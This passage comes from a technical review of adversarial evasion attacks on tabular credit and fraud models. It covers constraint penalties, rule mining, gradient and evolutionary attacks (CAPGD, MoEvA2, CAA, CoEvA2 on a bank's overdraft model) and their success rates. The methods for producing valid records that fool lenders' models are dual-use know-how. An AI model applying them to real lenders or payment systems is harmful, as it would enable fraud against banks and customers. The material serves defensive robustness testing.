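A rule *R* compares two numerical expressions, requires a feature *f* to take a value from a list, or joins two smaller rules with "and" or "or". ⋈ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. An expression *E* is a constant *c*, a feature's value $x_i$ in the original record, a feature's current value, or a combination of these using addition, subtraction, multiplication or division (∘).

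Rules can refer to a feature's original value, so they can restrict changes to one direction, as in "total accounts ≥ original total accounts". The language has no "if", but conditional rules can be written with "or". For example, "if the applicant has no earlier loans, the sum repaid is zero" becomes "earlier loans > 0 or sum repaid = 0".

To measure how close a failing record is to passing, which a pass-or-fail check can't do, Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty. The penalty is a number that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation. Some search algorithms use it to move towards feasible records.

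| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\, a-b)$ |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\, a-b+\tau)$, with τ a tiny positive number |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b \rvert$ |
| *a* is in a list | Distance from *a* to the nearest value in the list |
| Both of two rules | Sum of the two penalties |
| Either of two rules | Smaller of the two penalties |

The instalment rule for LCLD is an equality. With loan amount *L*, monthly interest rate *r* and a term of *T* months, the instalment is

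$$I = L\,\frac{r(1+r)^T}{(1+r)^T-1} .$$

A loan of $10,000 at 12 per cent a year over 36 months has *r* = 0.01 and an instalment of $332.14. If an attack cuts the amount to $9,000 but leaves the instalment at $332.14, the formula gives $298.93, so the penalty is 33.21 and the record is invalid. Changing the instalment to $298.93 repairs the record.

This check must use the monthly rate, since putting the annual rate of 0.12 into the formula gives an instalment of $1,220.64. It also needs a tolerance for rounding. The formula gives 332.1431 for the original loan, so a genuine record that shows $332.14 has a penalty of about 0.003 and would fail a test that required exactly zero.

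Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) automate this kind of repair in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. Their attack recalculates any feature that a rule sets equal to an expression after each step.

Inequalities are harder to repair because they don't determine a single correct value. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) requires that a borrower's open accounts not exceed their total accounts. A record with 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of 2. Either lowering the open accounts to 10 or raising the total to 12 would satisfy the rule.

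The inequality is also less strict than the process that produces the numbers. A borrower with 8 open accounts out of 10 can open another, giving 9 out of 11, or close one, giving 7 out of 10. The inequality accepts 9 out of 10 as well, which would require reopening a closed account.

A tester should put the fields on a common scale before adding their penalties. Otherwise, a record with both faults would score 33.21 + 2 = 35.21, which adds dollars to accounts and lets the instalment penalty far outweigh the other.

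### Rules from experts and rules from data

Among the studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 14 used relational rules written by experts and five extracted rules from data. Expert rules are few and easy to check. For LCLD, Simonetto and colleagues found ten relations, three of them linear. But experts have to write new rules for every dataset, and they can't be sure that the list is complete. Another 13 studies tried to avoid explicit rules, mostly by training a generator to imitate real records. This only weakly guarantees that the records are valid, and Dyrmishi and colleagues cite work in which up to 99 per cent of generated records broke the rules.

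In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues extract rules from sample records with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. It starts with every rule that can be written in a chosen form and deletes any that a sample record breaks. Every true rule of that form survives, because no valid record breaks it, but so does any false rule for which the sample has no counterexample. If no borrower in the data has a 60-month loan for a wedding, the algorithm may keep a rule that forbids such loans, and a test based on that rule will wrongly reject an attack that uses one.

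Sheatsley and colleagues treat the most general set of rules as the worst case for the defender, because it accepts the most records and so gives an attacker the most options. At the other extreme, a set of rules that exactly fit the training data would accept only the training records. The defender would learn nothing new from it, because the model's errors on those records are already known.

### Denial constraints

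CaFA, the attack system built by Ben-Tov and colleagues, uses a form of rule from database research called a denial constraint. It lists conditions that cannot all be true of a pair of records. One for loans could be

$$\neg\,(T = T' \;\wedge\; r = r' \;\wedge\; L < L' \;\wedge\; I > I') ,$$

which means that if two loans have the same term and rate, the smaller loan cannot have the larger instalment. To check a changed record, CaFA puts it in one place of the pair and a training record in the other.

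This invented rule catches the faulty loan from before because the changed record has a smaller amount ($9,000) but a larger instalment ($332.14) than a genuine loan of $9,500 with an instalment of $315.54. If the attacker had entered an instalment of $310, the record would pass that comparison. It would fail against a $9,200 loan with an instalment of $305.57, but only if the test included such a loan. Comparing the record with similar loans narrows the range of instalments the rule accepts, but it doesn't recover the instalment formula.

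CaFA finds its rules with a program called FastADC and allows each rule to fail on up to 1 per cent of the training data, so that one malformed record doesn't eliminate a good rule. To keep the search manageable, it compares a field in one record only with the same field in another. It therefore can't directly produce a rule that open accounts must not exceed total accounts.

The search produces far too many rules, so Ben-Tov and colleagues shortlist the 10,000 shortest. They score these by brevity, by how well the data supports them, and by how often pairs and single records break them. They keep the highest-scoring rules, along with the training records that best fit each one, which serve as comparisons. The researchers chose the weights in the score by hand, after looking at the rankings that different weights produced.

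They then measured both kinds of error on a dataset that records whether bank clients bought a product. Completeness is the share of genuine test records that pass the rules, and soundness is the share of records deliberately altered to break a known relation that the rules reject.

| Rule set | Rules to check | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
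| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The 7.9 per cent for Valiant's algorithm is consistent with the algorithm's theoretical guarantee that it never deletes a true rule, because the guarantee covers only rules of the chosen form. To make the computation feasible, Ben-Tov and colleagues sorted continuous values into four bins and used the simplest form of rule, which cannot capture a relation within a bin.

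The chosen set of rules offers the best balance but still rejects nearly 12 per cent of genuine clients, so no bank could use it as an entry check. When a model is tested, any attack that produces a record similar to theirs counts as a failure, even if the bank would accept the record.

The soundness figures also depend on four relations that experts supplied as ground truth. One requires a student to be single and no older than 35, but 0.2 per cent of clients in the data break this rule, and a married 40-year-old can be a student. A set of mined rules therefore scores better for rejecting some records that a bank would accept.

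### Moving a record back inside the rules

CaFA starts with a version of PGD that keeps integers whole and categories valid. It then freezes the features that contribute little to the attack, one at a time, so that fewer features change. If the result breaks a mined rule, CaFA passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy all of a set of logical conditions.

The solver may alter at most half of the features, starting with those subject to the fewest conditions. A binary search finds the smallest number of features it needs to alter. This step is a projection, but it doesn't take the model's prediction into account. Given a $9,000 loan with the wrong instalment, the solver might correct the instalment or put the amount back to $10,000, and changing the amount back would undo the attack.

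In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues had used a solver to repair records altered by ordinary PGD, but none of these attacks succeeded on LCLD. Either the repaired record no longer fooled the model or the solver found no repair within the budget. CaFA did better against ordinary neural networks.

| Dataset | Stage | Fooled the model | Obeyed the mined rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | Without projection | 94.0% | 49.6% | 47.4% |
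| | With projection | 63.5% | 93.3% | 58.5% |
| Bank clients | Without projection | 78.1% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| | With projection | 44.7% | 66.4% | 27.3% |
| Personal incomes | Without projection | 87.5% | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| | With projection | 65.2% | 61.7% | 32.4% |

After projection, many records no longer fooled the model, but so many more obeyed the rules that the share doing both rose. Ordinary PGD fooled the model every time, but at most 5 per cent of its records also obeyed the rules.

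Freezing features reduced the effort the attacks required, by CaFA's measure. Successful attacks changed on average 3.1 of 10 features for phishing, 4.1 of 11 for bank clients and 3.2 of 13 for incomes, compared with 5.5, 6.7 and 5.1 without freezing. Freezing also lowered the success rate by 8.5 percentage points on phishing and by about one point or less on the other two datasets. None of the datasets concerns fraud or loan default, so the percentages are weak evidence of how vulnerable a particular payment or credit model is.

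The choice of rules can matter more than the choice of attack. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded on about 78 per cent of records under a weak set of rules and about 30 per cent under a good one. Sheatsley and colleagues achieved a success rate of at most 60 per cent on the phishing data and concluded from their attacks that such rules make models considerably harder to fool. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6 per cent with the same kind of rules, which suggests that much of the apparent protection came from the weakness of the earlier attacks.

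### Feasible, plausible and true

Suppose someone who earns $36,000 a year asks for $35,000 over 36 months to pay for a holiday, and has 40 credit accounts, all of them open. The monthly instalment is correctly recorded as $1,162.50, based on 12 per cent interest, and the number of open accounts doesn't exceed the total. This record is feasible, since it satisfies every rule in this section, but so few real customers would send in such an application that it isn't plausible.

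The line between infeasible and implausible records varies by lender. Dyrmishi and colleagues list a cap on the loan as a share of income among the feasibility rules, but treat an income that clashes with the applicant's employment status as a matter of plausibility. In practice, the distinction depends on how the lender enforces each rule. The holiday loan is infeasible if the lender's software refuses any loan above 80 per cent of income, but only implausible if the software accepts it and an underwriter doubts it. A tester therefore needs to know what the software checks, and the lender's validation code shows this better than patterns in old loans. Of the 53 reviewed studies, 44 considered feasibility and only 11 considered plausibility.

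A merchant's name and code can each be valid but not match. For example, a payment to a petrol station called Main Street Fuel might have the code 0742, which belongs to vets. Only a table that links merchants to codes would expose the mismatch. Even then, the record might be genuine, because payment firms don't assign codes consistently.

The stronger objection is that a payer couldn't have produced this record by choice. Getting a different code means paying a different merchant, which also changes the name, location and terminal. A test should therefore change all the merchant's fields together, not the code alone.

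Suppose an applicant earns $60,000 but states $66,000. The figure is within range, the applicant controls the field, and the job title may well fit, so the record is feasible and plausible even though it is false. Catching the lie requires evidence from outside the record, such as confirmation from an employer, because no rule about the fields can do it. If the lender always asks for that evidence, the tester shouldn't treat stated income as freely mutable.

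### From features to actions

These rules all describe a row of numbers, but an attacker has to produce that row through real actions. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the rows the feature space and the real objects the problem space. They studied Android malware, where the objects are apps; here the objects are payments or loan applications. A function φ turns an object *z* into its features, *x* = φ(*z*), and often cannot be inverted. An attack may find a row that passes every rule but that no payment would produce.

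Pierazzi and colleagues ask researchers to state which changes the attacker can make, what the changed object must still achieve, whether it looks right to a person, and which automatic processing it must survive. A thief with a stolen card can choose among merchants but can't rewrite the bank's records, and must still gain something from the payment. The payment also has to get past the bank's blocking rules and any review by an analyst. People typically have to check by hand whether something looks right, which helps explain why rules about features seldom cover it.

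Making one change often alters other features. If δ is the change the attacker wants, the result is *x* + δ + η, where η represents what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. The repaired loan of $9,000 at 12 per cent, with its instalment of $298.93, obeys the instalment rule, but the lender sets the rate. If the lender charges 13 per cent on loans below $10,000, an applicant who asks for $9,000 will get an instalment of $303.25, and the tested record will never occur. Side effects can raise or lower the score, so the real application might do better or worse than the tested record.

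Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some evading row obeys the feature rules. Such a row is enough for a real attack if the attacker also knows how to bring about any change those rules allow. A thorough search that finds no evading row is therefore good evidence of safety, provided the rules allow everything that could really happen, which mined rules often don't. If the search does find one, someone still has to check whether a payer or applicant could produce it.

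Checking every candidate record takes a lot of effort, which is the main argument for working with features. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* cites earlier research on text, malware and network traffic suggesting that feature-space attacks with good rules can substitute for real attacks and take a fraction of the effort.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested how much CaFA's rules help by trying to make each attack's recommended changes to 11 real phishing pages. The best versions of the attack gave working pages that evaded the researchers' own detector in about 55 per cent of cases. Adding the mined rules brought no improvement over changing as few features as possible. The miner had found coarse relations, such as that a web address can't contain more digits than characters, but had missed finer ones between different proportions of links. Eleven pages are too few to settle the matter, but the likely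 reason is that the original page already obeys every real rule, including unwritten ones, so an attack that changes little has fewer chances to break one.

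## Algorithms that search within the rules

Suppose a lender's model rejects the loan from the last section, $10,000 over 36 months at 12 per cent, with an instalment of $332.14. A single gradient step might cut the amount by $500, cut the instalment by $50 and move the two term columns, for 36 and 60 months, from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1). Each change lowers the risk score, but the resulting application is invalid. The correct instalment for $9,500 is $315.54, not $282.14, and the term must be either 36 or 60 months.

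In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues ran ordinary PGD against a neural network trained on LCLD. The attack made the model misclassify 22.2 per cent of the records, but none of the changed records obeyed the rules. Repairing the finished records with a solver didn't help, so later methods apply the rules during the search.

### Adding the rules to the loss

C-PGD (constrained projected gradient descent), one of two attacks that Simonetto and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts the rule penalties from the loss that the attacker tries to increase. If *V*(*x′*) is the sum of a record's penalties, C-PGD looks for

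$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) - V(x+\delta) .$$

At each step it computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(R\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L - \nabla V)\big)\Big) ,$$

where α is the step size and Π pulls the record back within the distance limit. The slope of *V* covers only convex penalties, which have a single valley, so that moving downhill leads towards zero. The repair function *R* handles the other rules, such as the instalment formula, by updating the features involved.

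A penalty discourages rule violations but doesn't forbid them. Suppose a borrower has 10 accounts, all open, and a hypothetical model treats each additional open account as a good sign. If an eleventh open account adds 0.03 to the loss the attacker is maximizing and 0.01 to the penalty, the search will add it, breaking the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts. If the eleventh account adds 0.05 to the penalty instead, the search will stop at 10.

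On LCLD, C-PGD found rule-abiding records within the distance limit for 61.7 per cent of the loans and caused the model to misclassify 22.0 per cent, but it did both at once for only 9.85 per cent. Doubling the number of steps to 2,000 raised this to 10.75 per cent. C-PGD never succeeded on CTU-13, a dataset of network traffic with 360 relational rules. Simonetto and colleagues explain that with so many penalties, the slopes can point in different or even opposite directions.

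### Repairing the record after every step

The 2024 successor by Simonetto and colleagues, CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD), keeps the penalties but changes how the search moves. With $L'$ for the loss minus the penalties, each step is

$$z^{k+1} = P\big(x^k + \eta^k \nabla L'(x^k)\big),$$

$$x^{k+1} = R\Big(P\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)\Big) .$$

*P* is the projection onto the distance limit. The last term is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous move and makes the search less likely to zigzag. The step size η starts at twice the distance limit. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. CAPGD runs from two starting points, the original record and a random one nearby, because a search from the original alone can get stuck among invalid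 records.

*R* is the recalculation step from the last section. After the faulty gradient step above, it would change the instalment from $282.14 to $315.54, so the next step would start from an instalment that matches the amount. The 2024 paper presents this repair as new, although the 2021 formula already contained a more limited one.

Repair matters most where the rules include exact formulas. When CAPGD repaired the record at every step, a TabNet model on LCLD classified 6.3 per cent of the attacked loans correctly, compared with 30.4 per cent without repair. On the phishing and hospital datasets, whose rules are mostly inequalities or simple conditions, omitting repair made almost no difference.

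The attack repairs a record after projecting it, so the repaired record can end up outside the distance limit. A record therefore counts as a success only if it fools the model, obeys every rule and is still within the limit.

In the 2024 tests, the older attack, C-PGD, failed on every LCLD loan against all five neural networks. CAPGD reduced one network's accuracy from 68.3 to 0.2 per cent in ten steps. A tester who had used only C-PGD would have concluded that all five networks were safe.

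### Evolving a population of records

MoEvA2, the other attack from 2021, doesn't use gradients. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of changed records, combines them to make new ones and discards the worst. It tries to minimise three quantities at once:

$$f(x'), \qquad \|x'-x\|_p, \qquad V(x') .$$

The search evaluates each candidate by the model's score, the distance from the original record and the total rule penalty. A candidate succeeds if its score is below the threshold, its distance is at most ε and its penalty is zero.

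The population begins as copies of the original record, which satisfies the rules. In each generation, the algorithm selects pairs of parents, swaps consecutive fields between them and randomly alters some mutable fields in the children. These alterations stay within each field's range and preserve its type, so a column of zeros and ones never takes a fractional value. Children may still violate rules that link several fields.

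The algorithm then decides which candidates to keep. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three quantities and better on at least one. In this invented population, the threshold is 0.50 and the distance limit is 0.20.

| Candidate | Score | Distance | Rule penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0 |

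B dominates C, so the algorithm discards C first. A, B and D do not dominate one another, and only D is a successful attack. The algorithm keeps B, even though it breaks a rule, because combining it with A or D might produce a valid record with a lower score. When too many candidates remain, the algorithm favours a varied selection.

MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.5 per cent of the LCLD loans, compared with 9.85 per cent for C-PGD against the same neural network. MoEvA2 ran for 100 generations, but 50 were enough to reach 95.5 per cent.

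The same search works on tree models because it needs only their scores. A gradient attack has no direction to follow on these models, since their scores stay flat between cut points. If a tree splits on whether a loan is above $9,600, a random change from $10,000 to $9,400 crosses the cut point and can lower the score.

MoEvA2 succeeded on 41.5 per cent of the LCLD loans against a random forest, which averages many separately trained trees. The flat stretches may explain some of the drop, since many small changes leave the score unchanged and the algorithm has no basis for choosing among them. An older attack designed for trees, which flips the yes-or-no answers in a tree one after another, fooled the forest on 11.9 per cent of the loans but never produced a valid record.

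### An early test on a bank's overdraft system

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues had already tried evolutionary search on a real credit system in 2020. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, they attacked a model that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, had built to decide on overdrafts. When a payment exceeded the customer's balance, the model either approved the overdraft or recommended refusing it. An employee could overrule that recommendation, but nobody reviewed approvals before the money left.

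The model was a random forest of 500 trees with 46 input features and 80 per cent test accuracy. The system had processed more than 400,000 requests over 30 months. The researchers let the attacker change 16 features and fixed the other 30, including the bank's risk rating of the customer and totals built up over time. The bank kept the actual features and rules confidential, so the paper gives similar examples, such as a debt ratio that must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income. The requested amount also had to exceed the balance, and an attack counted only if it obtained more than 1,000 currency units.

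Three existing attacks produced misclassified requests in 17 to 80 per cent of cases, but all of those requests broke the rules. Two of the three were gradient attacks, which the researchers ran on a neural network trained to imitate the forest.

Their own method, CoEvA2, combines four objectives into one number to minimise:

$$F(x') = 2\,p(x') + d(x',x) + \frac{100}{a(x')} + 1000\,v(x') .$$

Here *p* is the model's estimated probability that the request should be refused, *d* is the distance from the original, *a* is the scaled overdraft amount and *v* is the average rule violation. The weights reflect the bank's priorities, with validity first and money second. MoEvA2 later compared candidates on each objective separately, which removed the need to choose weights.

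CoEvA2 succeeded on 8.45 per cent of 4,000 requests that the model had correctly refused, and produced more than 13,000 valid attacks from them. When Ghamizi and colleagues removed the distance objective, none of the results obeyed the rules. When they removed the amount objective, the attack fooled the model with valid records on 18.8 per cent of requests, but none obtained the required 1,000 units.

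Within about 200 generations, the successful attacks typically reached the largest overdraft the system allowed. A request that large is feasible but would hardly be plausible from most customers. The test also showed that little else would prevent a large loss once the model was fooled. A lower limit on automatic approvals would reduce that loss without any change to the model.

To repair the system, the researchers retrained the forest on 4,000 of the attacks with their correct labels, then ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 new requests, and it found no valid attack. They suggested running the new model beside the old one and treating an overdraft that only the old model approves as a likely attack. They call the improved system immune to the attack, but they tested only one search method with one set of settings. They also don't report the retrained model's accuracy on ordinary requests, so any loss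 of accuracy from retraining is unknown.

Running the search on 4,000 requests took about 24 days on six processor cores, or nearly nine minutes per request.

### Running the cheap attack first

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which Simonetto and colleagues published in 2024, saves time by running CAPGD on every record and then MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD failed. The combination also finds more attacks, because each method succeeds on some records where the other fails. Across all the datasets and models tested, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records and only MoEvA2 succeeded on 953.

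The table gives the results on LCLD. Accuracy is the percentage of bad loans that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and an invalid record counts as a failed attack.

| Model | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | MoEvA2 time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 124 s | 83 s |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 50 s | 10 s |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 49 s | 13 s |
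| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 60 s | 57 s |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 68 s | 23 s |

All five are neural networks designed for tabular data. CAPGD took between 1 and 5 seconds on each. CAA took 80 per cent less time than MoEvA2 alone on RLN, where CAPGD left almost no examples for MoEvA2 to attack. It took only 5 per cent less time on STG, where CAPGD left nearly all of them.

STG kept most of its accuracy. It learns to switch off input features it doesn't need, so it may depend less on those an attacker can change, but the paper doesn't test this explanation. A version of the cost-guided graph search described earlier lowered STG's accuracy to 53.0 per cent, a slightly better result than CAA's, but took 191 seconds. It was much weaker than CAA against the other four models.

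The distance limit suits loan data poorly. The 2021 tests scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and allowed an L2 distance of up to 0.2 on LCLD. If the highest income in the data were $900,000, an applicant could overstate income by as much as $180,000 if nothing else changed. But switching a one-hot category has a distance of 1.41, so the attacker couldn't change the loan's purpose, even though an applicant could easily state a different one. The 2024 tests used an L2 limit of 0.5, which would still rule out such a switch under the same scaling. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can greatly misstate numbers but can't change a category.

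### Attacks on tabular foundation models

TabPFN, from the first section, and the similar TabICL are tabular foundation models, each of which reads a labelled table as its context. An attacker can fool them without altering that context. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) gave each model a clean context of up to 10,000 records and attacked only the new rows. On LCLD, CAA reduced the accuracy of TabPFN's second version from 59.7 to 9.0 per cent, and that of TabICL from 59.6 to 10.2 per cent. Pretraining gave them no special protection, although RLN, TabNet, TabTransformer and VIME did even worse.

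The attacker in these tests can see the model's weights and its context. A more realistic attacker might build a surrogate model, and a foundation model is convenient for this because it needs only a sample of labelled records. Djilani and colleagues submitted the records that CAA had produced against one model to the others. The table shows the models' remaining accuracy on LCLD.

| Records made against | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFN | TabICL |
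|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| The target itself | 27.5 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 10.1 |
| VIME | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| RLN | 7.8 | 11.8 | 19.9 | 22.6 |
| TabPFN | 30.8 | 32.7 | – | 22.7 |
| TabICL | 34.8 | 36.8 | 26.0 | – |

Foundation models can therefore generate attacks that transfer to other models. Records made against TabPFN cut XGBoost's accuracy by more than half. But on loan data, two ordinary neural networks were far better surrogates for the tree models. Foundation models did better as surrogates on the hospital data, where records made against TabICL lowered XGBoost's accuracy from 80.4 to 56.7 per cent, among the best results for any surrogate. STG resisted transfer on the LCLD loan data, keeping 65.0 per cent accuracy against records made with either foundation model.

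The random forest column also shows that the forest was less robust than the direct attack suggested. Attacking it directly left an accuracy of 27.5 per cent, but records made against VIME left only 6.5 per cent. The direct search therefore missed valid attacks on at least another 21 per cent of the loans. CAPGD can't run on trees, so the direct attack relied entirely on evolutionary search. Gradient attacks on a neural network may push a record further into the region that many models classify as safe. Tests of a tree-based credit model should include transferred attacks as well as a direct search.

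Keeping a foundation model's context secret offers little protection. Djilani and colleagues gave the attacker's copy of the model a different sample of LCLD loans as context, and the resulting attacks transferred to the target better than those made with the target's exact context.

### Newer ways of keeping records valid

Diffusion models offer another kind of repair. They learn to remove noise from damaged examples, and in doing so they learn what real data looks like. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, alternate a few PGD steps with a few denoising steps in a method called CARDIFF. After each denoising step, they move the record in the direction that reduces its rule violations fastest:

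$$x_{t-1} = x'_{t-1} - \gamma_t \,\frac{\nabla \Phi(x'_{t-1})}{\|\nabla \Phi(x'_{t-1})\|} .$$

Here $x'_{t-1}$ is the denoised record, Φ is the sum of the squared violations of six LCLD rules, and $\gamma_t$ sets the size of the correction.

| Attack | Accuracy left | Rule violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

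CARDIFF broke the rules far less than the other attacks and fooled the model more often than PGD or C-PGD. But a lender's software accepts or rejects each record, so a lower average violation helps only if more records reach zero, and Dogoulis and colleagues don't report how many did. If the instalment were the only fault and the units were dollars, a Φ of 1.8 would mean an error of about $1.34, enough for rejection if the software recalculates the instalment. The paper also doesn't explain CAPGD's very high average violation, which is odd because CAPGD recalculates such features at every step. CARDIFF needs rules with a usable slope, so it can't directly enforce if-then rules or whole-number choices.

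In *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025) present TCGE (Tabular Constraint Guaranteed Evasion), an algorithm that takes the change proposed by an existing white-box or black-box attack that ignores the rules and applies as much of it as the rules permit. For example, an attack might try to raise a borrower's open accounts from 8 to 15 when the borrower has only 10 accounts in total. If the total stays fixed, open accounts can rise only to 10. The paper reports that, across four domains, TCGE produced valid attacks with little extra running time and got better results than a specialised method for constrained tables.

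The guarantee covers only the rules the tester supplies, and the largest permitted change isn't always the attacker's best choice. A borrower whose ten accounts are all open may look more suspicious than one with nine open, and nine may already be enough to pass.

Another option is to train a generator that produces changed records in a single step, then correct any errors in its output. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models* describes this approach and gives speed as its main advantage over repeated optimisation.

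Repairing a record after a gradient step has another weakness, which is that the gradient doesn't anticipate the repair. CAPGD may lower the loan amount without taking into account that the instalment will fall too. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, include such effects in the search. Their attack, LCSA, first learns from data which fields depend on which others. The change to field *j* is then

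$$\delta_j = \nu_j + \big[g_j(\text{changed parents}) - g_j(\text{original parents})\big] ,$$

where $\nu_j$ is the direct change, the parents are the fields on which *j* depends, and $g_j$ is the learned relation. If the amount falls from $10,000 to $9,500, a well-learned relation lowers the instalment by about $16.60, and the gradient includes the effect of that fall on the score.

LCSA beat earlier attacks in 45 of 50 test settings. It replaces handwritten rules with a limit on how unlikely a record may be under the learned relations. An instalment that is wrong by a few dollars could meet that limit and still fail a lender's check.

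### What each method needs

Except where noted, success in this table is the share of initially correct decisions that the attack reversed with a valid record. The tests used different models and distance limits, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Model access | Are the records feasible? | Cost per record | Success on credit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGD | Gradients | Not guaranteed | 10 to 2,000 steps | 9.85% in 2021; none on five later models |
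| CAPGD | Gradients | Formulas repaired, other rules penalised | 10 steps from each of two starts | 16% to nearly 100% |
| CoEvA2 | Scores | Not guaranteed | About 400,000 scores | 8.45% on a bank's system |
| MoEvA2 | Scores | Not guaranteed | About 10,000 scores | 17% to 99% on neural networks; 42% on a random forest |
| CAA | Gradients and scores; scores alone for trees | Final check removes invalid records | CAPGD, then MoEvA2 if needed | 19% to 100% on neural networks; 57% on a random forest; 85% on XGBoost |
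| CARDIFF | Gradients | Not guaranteed | Repeated PGD and denoising steps | 39.8% accuracy left, some rules still broken |
| TCGE | Depends on the attack it extends | Guaranteed for the stated rules | Slightly above the original attack | No comparable figure |
| LCSA | Gradients | Likely under learned relations | Gradient steps, after learning the relations | No comparable figure |

Few outsiders could meet these requirements against a live lender. MoEvA2's 10,000 scores take little computing power on a tester's own machine, but an applicant can't submit 10,000 versions of one application, and many of the intermediate versions would break the rules. In the 2023 version of CAA, Simonetto and colleagues describe a monitoring system that quarantines such records and returns a plain rejection, so the attacker learns very little.

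MoEvA2 guides its search by tracking gradual falls in the model's score, but most lenders reveal only their decision. An attacker would therefore need a surrogate model or a method that works from decisions alone, such as the one in *Boundary on the Table* (2025). Defenders can use any of these methods because they have full access to their own models.

### What a failed search shows

If a search finds a valid evading record, the model has a weakness under the stated rules. A search can miss such a record even when one exists, so the model's accuracy after an attack is an upper limit on its true robustness.

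Some published results can only be explained by the search failing to find attacks that exist. When Simonetto and colleagues raised CAA's distance limit on LCLD from 1 to 5, STG's accuracy under attack rose from 38.5 to 48.9 per cent. The larger limit allows every record that the smaller one does, so with a perfect search accuracy would have fallen or stayed the same. CAA did worse because it had to search a much larger space in the same number of steps.

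A model that seems robust can also fail when the attack runs for more steps. On the network-traffic data, an RLN model kept 94 per cent accuracy against CAA with 100 generations of evolutionary search, but its accuracy fell below 40 per cent with 200 generations and to zero with 1,000. Two other models, TabTransformer and STG, stayed at about 95 per cent throughout. That makes their robustness more credible, but it doesn't prove that no attack exists.

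A tester can get a tighter limit by running several kinds of attack, including transferred ones, and counting a record as safe only if all of them fail. The tester should also increase each search's budget until the result stops changing, and report the budget with the result.

Proving that no evading record exists under the given rules requires a complete method, such as a solver that will find one if it exists. Ghamizi and colleagues tried a solver-based attack on tree models using a public home-equity credit dataset. The dataset had only simple rules and half as many features as the bank's system, but after 20 hours the attack hadn't produced any valid records. They concluded that such solvers don't scale well enough for this task.

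## Changing amounts and timestamps when the model sees aggregates

The attacks in the last section edit the model's input columns. That is fairly realistic for a loan application, where the applicant fills in several of those columns. For a payment, the bank computes most of the columns, so someone who has taken over an account can choose an amount and a time but can't enter a lower daily total.

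### From one transfer to many inputs

Suppose a customer transfers €40 at 09:00 on Monday, €60 at 13:00 and €50 at 20:30. At 21:00, a fraudster with access to the account transfers €200. The detector's inputs for the last 24 hours are then a count of 4, a sum of €350 and a mean of €87.50.

An attack borrowed from image research changes the amount, count, sum and mean independently. It might produce an amount of €200 with a daily sum of €170, which the detector would accept. No transfer can result in that combination, because a €200 transfer alone adds €200 to the daily sum.

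A rule that the sum can't be smaller than the amount would catch this error. But a row with an amount of €200, a count of 4, a sum of €300 and a mean of €75 satisfies that rule, and its mean equals its sum divided by its count. The row is still impossible for this customer, whose three earlier transfers add up to €150, so the sum should be €350. Rules about a single row can't detect the problem because they don't use the customer's earlier transfers.

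For a transfer of amount *a* at time *t*, the bank computes the count and sum over a window of length *w* as

$$n_w = 1 + \#\{i : t - t_i < w\}, \qquad S_w = a + \sum_{i:\; t-t_i < w} a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ and $t_i$ are the amounts and times of the earlier transfers. The attacker can't alter those transfers, and every window uses the same *a* and *t*. A detector may have dozens of such inputs, but each new transfer gives the attacker only two numbers to choose.

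*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) considers an attack that raises a card's daily transaction count from 5 to 12. Seven more transactions would have to fall inside the one-day window, and moving existing ones there would also change the model's inputs for other transactions.

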